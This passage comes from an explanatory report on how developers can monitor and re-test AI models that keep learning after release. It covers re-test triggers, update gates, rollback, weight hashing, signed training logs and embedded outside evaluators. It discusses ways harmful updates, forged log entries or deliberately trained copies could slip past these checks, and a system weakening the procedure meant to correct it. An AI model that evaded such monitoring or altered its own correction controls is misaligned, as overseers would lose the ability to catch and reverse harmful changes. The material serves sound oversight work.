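- (c) Security researchers use the model for legitimate work, and it learns from them to find software vulnerabilities. Its score on exercises in this skill rises from 20% by 0.1 points a day.

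The next table shows when each trigger would fire if an ordinary update moves the weights by 0.9, the distance threshold is 7, and the compute threshold is 6.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, the amount evaluators used to fine-tune the snapshot.

| Trigger | (a) Weaker refusals | (b) One bad batch | (c) Finding vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Day 8 to 61 | Day 8 to 61 | Day 8 to 61 |
| Update compute | Never | Never | Never |
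| Canary evaluation | About day 24 | Never | About day 100, if it includes these exercises |
| Elapsed time | Day 182 | Day 182 | Day 182 |
| Capability signals | Months, if users report incidents | One to ten months | Weeks or months, if researchers report what they find |
| Declared changes | Day 1, if an auditor finds banned training data | Day 1, with a probability of about 86% | About day 100, if the plan limits this skill |

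The distance trigger fires on the same days in all three cases, and would fire on those days even if nothing had gone wrong, because it responds to the movement from ordinary learning. Changing 200 examples out of roughly 100,000 barely affects one day's movement. Whether it fires on day 8 or day 61 depends on whether the updates point the same way.

Triggering a re-test early can even do harm in case (a). On day 8 the model complies with 1.4% of harmful requests, and distinguishing that from 1% takes about 11,600 prompts per version. A smaller test would probably pass the model, and 1.4% would become the new baseline. If this happened repeatedly, the baseline would rise a little each time. A rule can prevent this by also setting a limit, such as 3%, that doesn't change with the baseline.

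The compute trigger would fire on day 300, but the six-month re-evaluation on day 182 resets the count first. The compute trigger would fire before the six-month date only if the developer sped up to more than about 82 million tokens a day.

The canary result for case (c) assumes that the developer runs 290 exercises on a copy that no longer refuses them. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise on day 100, when the score reaches 30%.

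In case (b), the figure for declared changes assumes that an auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen examples from each day's data and recognises a bad one. If the auditor reads 1,000 from a whole month's data, the chance of finding a bad example falls to about 6%. The other triggers can force a re-evaluation without exposing the problem, because the experts may not test that programming language either. The behaviour could then go undetected through several full re-evaluations until a user reports it.

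### Requiring one alarm or several

The simplest combined rule orders a full re-evaluation when any trigger fires. Suppose three triggers have independent false-alarm rates of 5%, 3% and 2% a month. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month is

1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 9.7%

or a little over one false alarm a year. Requiring all three to fire nearly eliminates false alarms but misses most real changes. For the next table, suppose the same triggers have 80%, 50% and 30% chances of catching a real change during the month.

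| A re-evaluation is due when | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the change |
|---|---|---|
| Any trigger fires | 9.7% | 93% |
| At least two fire | 0.3% | 55% |
| All three fire | 0.003% | 12% |

These figures depend on the triggers making independent errors. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how shared errors affect a set of tests that an update to an AI agent's stored skills must pass. If two tests each miss 20% of harmful updates and their errors are independent, only 4% of harmful updates get past both. If the tests miss the same updates, 20% still get past both.

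Distance and compute both rise with the amount of training, so both tend to miss a small harmful update. Adding a canary to either helps more than using the two together. Adding user reports helps further, because they can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test.

### A rule with three levels

A developer can run small checks after each update and respond to an alarm with a medium-sized test before deciding whether to order a four-week assessment. This keeps the sensitivity of the any-trigger rule without requiring the full assessment after every alarm.

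| Level | When it runs | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Quick checks | After every update | Distance, update compute and 770 canary prompts |
| Medium test | When a quick check raises an alarm, or a serious report arrives | 2,000 fresh prompts, 290 vulnerability exercises and a day of expert red-teaming |
| Full re-evaluation | When the medium test confirms a change, the distance passes 12, or six months have passed | The whole safety assessment |

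If the quick checks together have the 9.7% false-alarm rate above, and the medium test wrongly confirms 5% of those alarms, an unnecessary full re-evaluation happens about once in 17 years, not counting those triggered by date or distance. If the medium test also recognises 80% of real changes, the two levels together catch about 74%, and the rest are missed until another trigger fires.

The medium test creates a new way to miss case (b). When the distance alarm goes off, the developer dismisses it because the medium test contains nothing about the rare programming language and so finds no problem. The rule therefore has a second distance threshold, set at 12, that requires a full re-evaluation whatever the medium test finds. This is slightly below the smallest distance at which the model failed in the developer's invented rehearsals. The model would reach it in 14 days if all its updates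 pointed the same way, and in 178 days if they were at right angles to one another.

METR's example framework has a similar structure. Its hypothetical developer can use light tests to identify a material change, which then requires a full assessment. The developer also fully assesses its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with the same exceptions as in the EU's code.

A medium test that finds nothing shouldn't reset the baseline, because it covers much less than the original assessment.

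### Holding an update back before release

A gate holds an update back until it passes its tests, whereas a trigger fires after people have started using the update. Suppose a service gets 100 harmful requests a day, and an update raises harmful compliance from 1% to 3%, which adds two harmful answers a day. If a cumulative chart took eight days to detect the jump, about 16 extra harmful answers would go out first. A gate with 770 prompts would stop the update before release about 80% of the time.

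A gate that uses only the latest answers is weaker against slow drift. On day 10 of case (a), it has only a 14% chance of stopping the update. The developer can use each day's canary answers to decide whether to release the update, and combine them with earlier days' answers to decide whether to re-test.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a working gate for a four-billion-weight model that trains on tasks it proposes for itself. A new version must pass four checks using material it wasn't trained on. One requires a statistically significant improvement, and another limits any drop in accuracy on each earlier release's test set to five points. A check that nobody has run counts as a failure. This rule is worth copying, because otherwise a developer could get a bad update through by skipping the test it would fail.

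Another approach is to test the possible changes in advance. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) compares five ways of deploying updates to an AI system that analyses data. One of them, Learn then Test, checks every setting on a fixed menu before the first update and limits the chance of approving any bad one. This works when the developer can list the possible changes, but nobody can list every set of weights that a day of user data might produce.

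How strict a gate should be depends on the harm from a bad update. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* gives the condition under which releasing updates does more good than harm on average:

παG > (1 − π)βL

Here π is the share of proposed updates that are beneficial, α and β are the shares of beneficial and harmful updates that the gate accepts, G is the average gain from a beneficial update, and L is the average loss from a harmful one. Suppose 95% of updates are beneficial, the gate accepts 90% of those, and L is 100 times G. The gate must then accept fewer than about 17% of harmful updates. If L is 1,000 times G, the limit is 1.7%. The formula is less useful for rare catastrophes, because nobody knows how to estimate L for them.

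Qi and colleagues recommend three gates for AI agents. The agent first replays known incidents and must show no regression on the most serious ones. It then faces simulated attacks and unusual situations, with a limit on the rate of catastrophic outcomes, such as 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 scenarios without a catastrophe. Finally, the agent either runs on real inputs without affecting anything or serves a small share of users. The operator's software automatically restores the old version after a violation.

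The last gate is good at finding common faults but not rare misuse. In the example above, 1% of users would together send only one harmful request a day.

### What to do when a trigger fires

Once a full re-evaluation is due, the developer should take these steps:

1. Stop the model from learning, so that it doesn't change during the assessment.
2. Freeze a copy of the weights, together with the system's memory, tools and settings.
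3. Return users to the evaluated snapshot, or restrict what they can do with the current version.
4. Run the full re-evaluation on the frozen copy.
5. If the copy passes, release it and make it the new baseline. If it fails, keep the old baseline and correct the problem.

Freezing only the weights isn't enough, because the running system can still differ from the one reviewers approved. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that changing an agent's stored skills can alter its behaviour even when the model is fixed. They also point out that correcting a fault means correcting any memories, merged weights and running processes that inherited it. Restoring an old version of the model can't undo the faulty version's effects elsewhere, such as insecure code that a customer has already installed.

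Liu and colleagues argue that the main drawback of learning after release is losing certification, since benchmark results, red-team reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of stored weights. Returning to the snapshot has the practical advantage of making those documents apply again immediately. But if the snapshot has the same problem, such as a newly discovered way around its refusals, the developer has to restrict use or improve the safeguards.

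If the cause is one bad batch, the developer can go back to the snapshot and repeat the later updates without that batch. Repeating 182 daily updates on the invented model takes about 3.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or less than three hours on 1,000 processors. This is faster than a four-week assessment, but it produces new weights that nobody has tested.

The developer should also add the fault to its regular tests. In the poisoned-benchmark experiment that Pu and colleagues describe, a clean benchmark didn't remove the insecure instruction, but a benchmark that specifically penalised the flaw did in the run tested.

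When a system takes part in its own updates, Pu and colleagues recommend keeping final approval, permissions and the power to restore old versions where the system can't modify them. Otherwise, an update could weaken the procedure meant to correct it.

### When every user has a separate copy

Some products may give each user a copy that learns separately. All the copies start from the same snapshot, but a developer with a million of them can't give each one a full re-evaluation. It can test a random sample instead. If a share q of the copies is harmful, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one is

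1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If the share of harmful copies, q, is 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 copies has a 95% chance of including at least one. The chance of detecting one is lower if the test sometimes fails to recognise a harmful copy.

The 770-prompt canary flags too many harmless copies to be used alone. A sample of 3,000 copies would contain about three harmful ones, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the canary would also flag about 150 harmless ones. Re-testing the flagged copies with 2,000 fresh prompts removes most of these false alarms. The two stages together detect about 78% of copies whose harmful compliance has risen from 1% to 3%, so the developer needs to sample about 3,840 copies to keep the 95% probability. It would then expect to find about three harmful copies and two false alarms. The first stage would take six processors a day.

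After finding three harmful copies, the developer still has to find the other 997 or so among the million. To do that, it has to work out what the three have in common, such as similar conversations in their training data, and search for other copies with the same feature. If it can't find a common cause, it can return every copy to the snapshot, but users would lose everything their copies had learned.

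A random sample also gives little protection against someone who deliberately trains a copy to be harmful, because any particular copy has less than a 0.4% chance of being in the sample. The developer therefore needs to run quick checks on every copy, and can use the results to choose some for closer testing. Suppose half the harmful copies are among the 1% that have moved furthest from the snapshot. One in 20 copies in that group is then harmful, and testing 59 copies from the group has a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful copy. But distance may not identify harmful copies this well, so the developer should still test a random sample of the rest.

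### Checking that the weights are the right ones

Outsiders need evidence for any number a developer reports. Publishing each version's cryptographic hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, can show them which versions existed and when, without revealing the weights. Hashing the invented model's 140-gigabyte file takes a minute or two, and publishing the result costs almost nothing.

Showing that users receive the hashed version is harder. In a scheme from *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the provider publishes a commitment to the audited model, which works like a hash with added randomness. With each answer, the provider supplies a cryptographic proof that it came from the committed model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes less work, in which the verifier follows one randomly chosen path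 through the network and checks at each step that the reported signal is consistent with the committed weights.

Another method, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), uses trusted hardware. A protected part of the computer hashes the weights when it starts and signs the result, so a regulator can confirm which model ran. This single measurement suits a fixed model, but a learning model would need a new one after every update. All three methods are research proposals, while ordinary hashing is ready to use.

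A hash can't show how far a model's weights have moved, because changing one weight changes the whole hash. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes a zero-knowledge proof that would convince an auditor that the movement is below a limit without revealing the weights. The developer multiplies each weight's change by a random +1 or −1 and adds up the results. The total is usually similar in size to the Euclidean distance between the old and new weights, so a large total suggests a large movement. The developer repeats this with new random signs and proves that every total is below a cut-off.

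Shang and colleagues tested a prototype on GPT-2, which is small by today's standards, and found that the proofs stayed compact. But their settings seem too loose for this purpose. With a distance limit of 7 and an accepted error rate of one in a million, their formulas give two totals and a cut-off of about 39. A model that had moved by 14 would pass almost 99% of the time, although the paper's theorem implies that anything more than about 5% over the limit should fail. Averaging the squares of a few hundred totals would estimate the distance much more accurately. Even an accurate proof would cover only distance, and Shang and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour.

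### Signed logs and secret tests

A signed log can show how one version became the next. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record fingerprints of the weights and data at every training step in a log that nobody can edit without breaking its chain of signatures. Their system also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data produce the recorded weights. They tested it on models of 100 million to two billion weights. At the largest size, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

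Random checks catch repeated cheating more reliably than a single false entry. If the system repeats 1% of steps, one forged step has a 99% chance of going unchecked, while 300 forged steps have only about a 5% chance of all going unchecked. One step can be enough to change a fragile model's behaviour. Small daily updates take little compute to repeat in full, and an auditor could repeat a day of the invented model's training in about 15 processor-hours. The auditor would need the user data and closely matching software and hardware.

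The log also can't show that the data were harmless, so somebody still has to inspect them. Liu and Sharma's practical version relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own machines, and they assume the developer can't forge its behaviour. The system is still a research prototype. Ordinary record-keeping is easier, and *The Frontier Must Grow* already saves each release's parent, training data, settings and gate results.

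An outsider can also hold a secret canary. Qi and colleagues recommend keeping test sets hidden and replacing them regularly. Tools for sending prompts and monitoring an API already exist, and some cost a few dollars a year, but writing the prompts costs much more. Assuming each new prompt costs $5, using 770 a day would cost about $1.4 million a year, while a cumulative chart that uses 100 a day would cost about $180,000.

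### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can inspect information that developers won't publish. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, or about two person-years of work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December 2026, with access that Transluce says is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a board committee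 will receive the complete report.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read its internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of what chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

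These projects are also shorter than a re-testing cycle. The invented model would receive 42 updates in six weeks and about 120 in four months, while the six-month rule allows 182 between full re-evaluations. An evaluator who leaves before the cycle ends can't tell whether the developer ignores a later alarm.

Evaluators are funded in different ways. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and has discussed pilots in which nonprofit evaluators would use their own money. Direct payment gives an evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting the company, but nonprofits may not be able to afford permanent teams at several developers.

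Control over publication is another point of dispute. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed people, that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't want approval over full reports but would remove confidential information.

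For re-testing, a few narrow permissions may matter more than general access. If an evaluator could load any version they chose from the published list of hashes and run secret prompts on it, they could check the developer's distance and canary figures directly. OpenAI gives its assessors access to some saved versions of its models, training data and monitoring systems. But OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, so an evaluator on those terms couldn't insist on testing a particular version.
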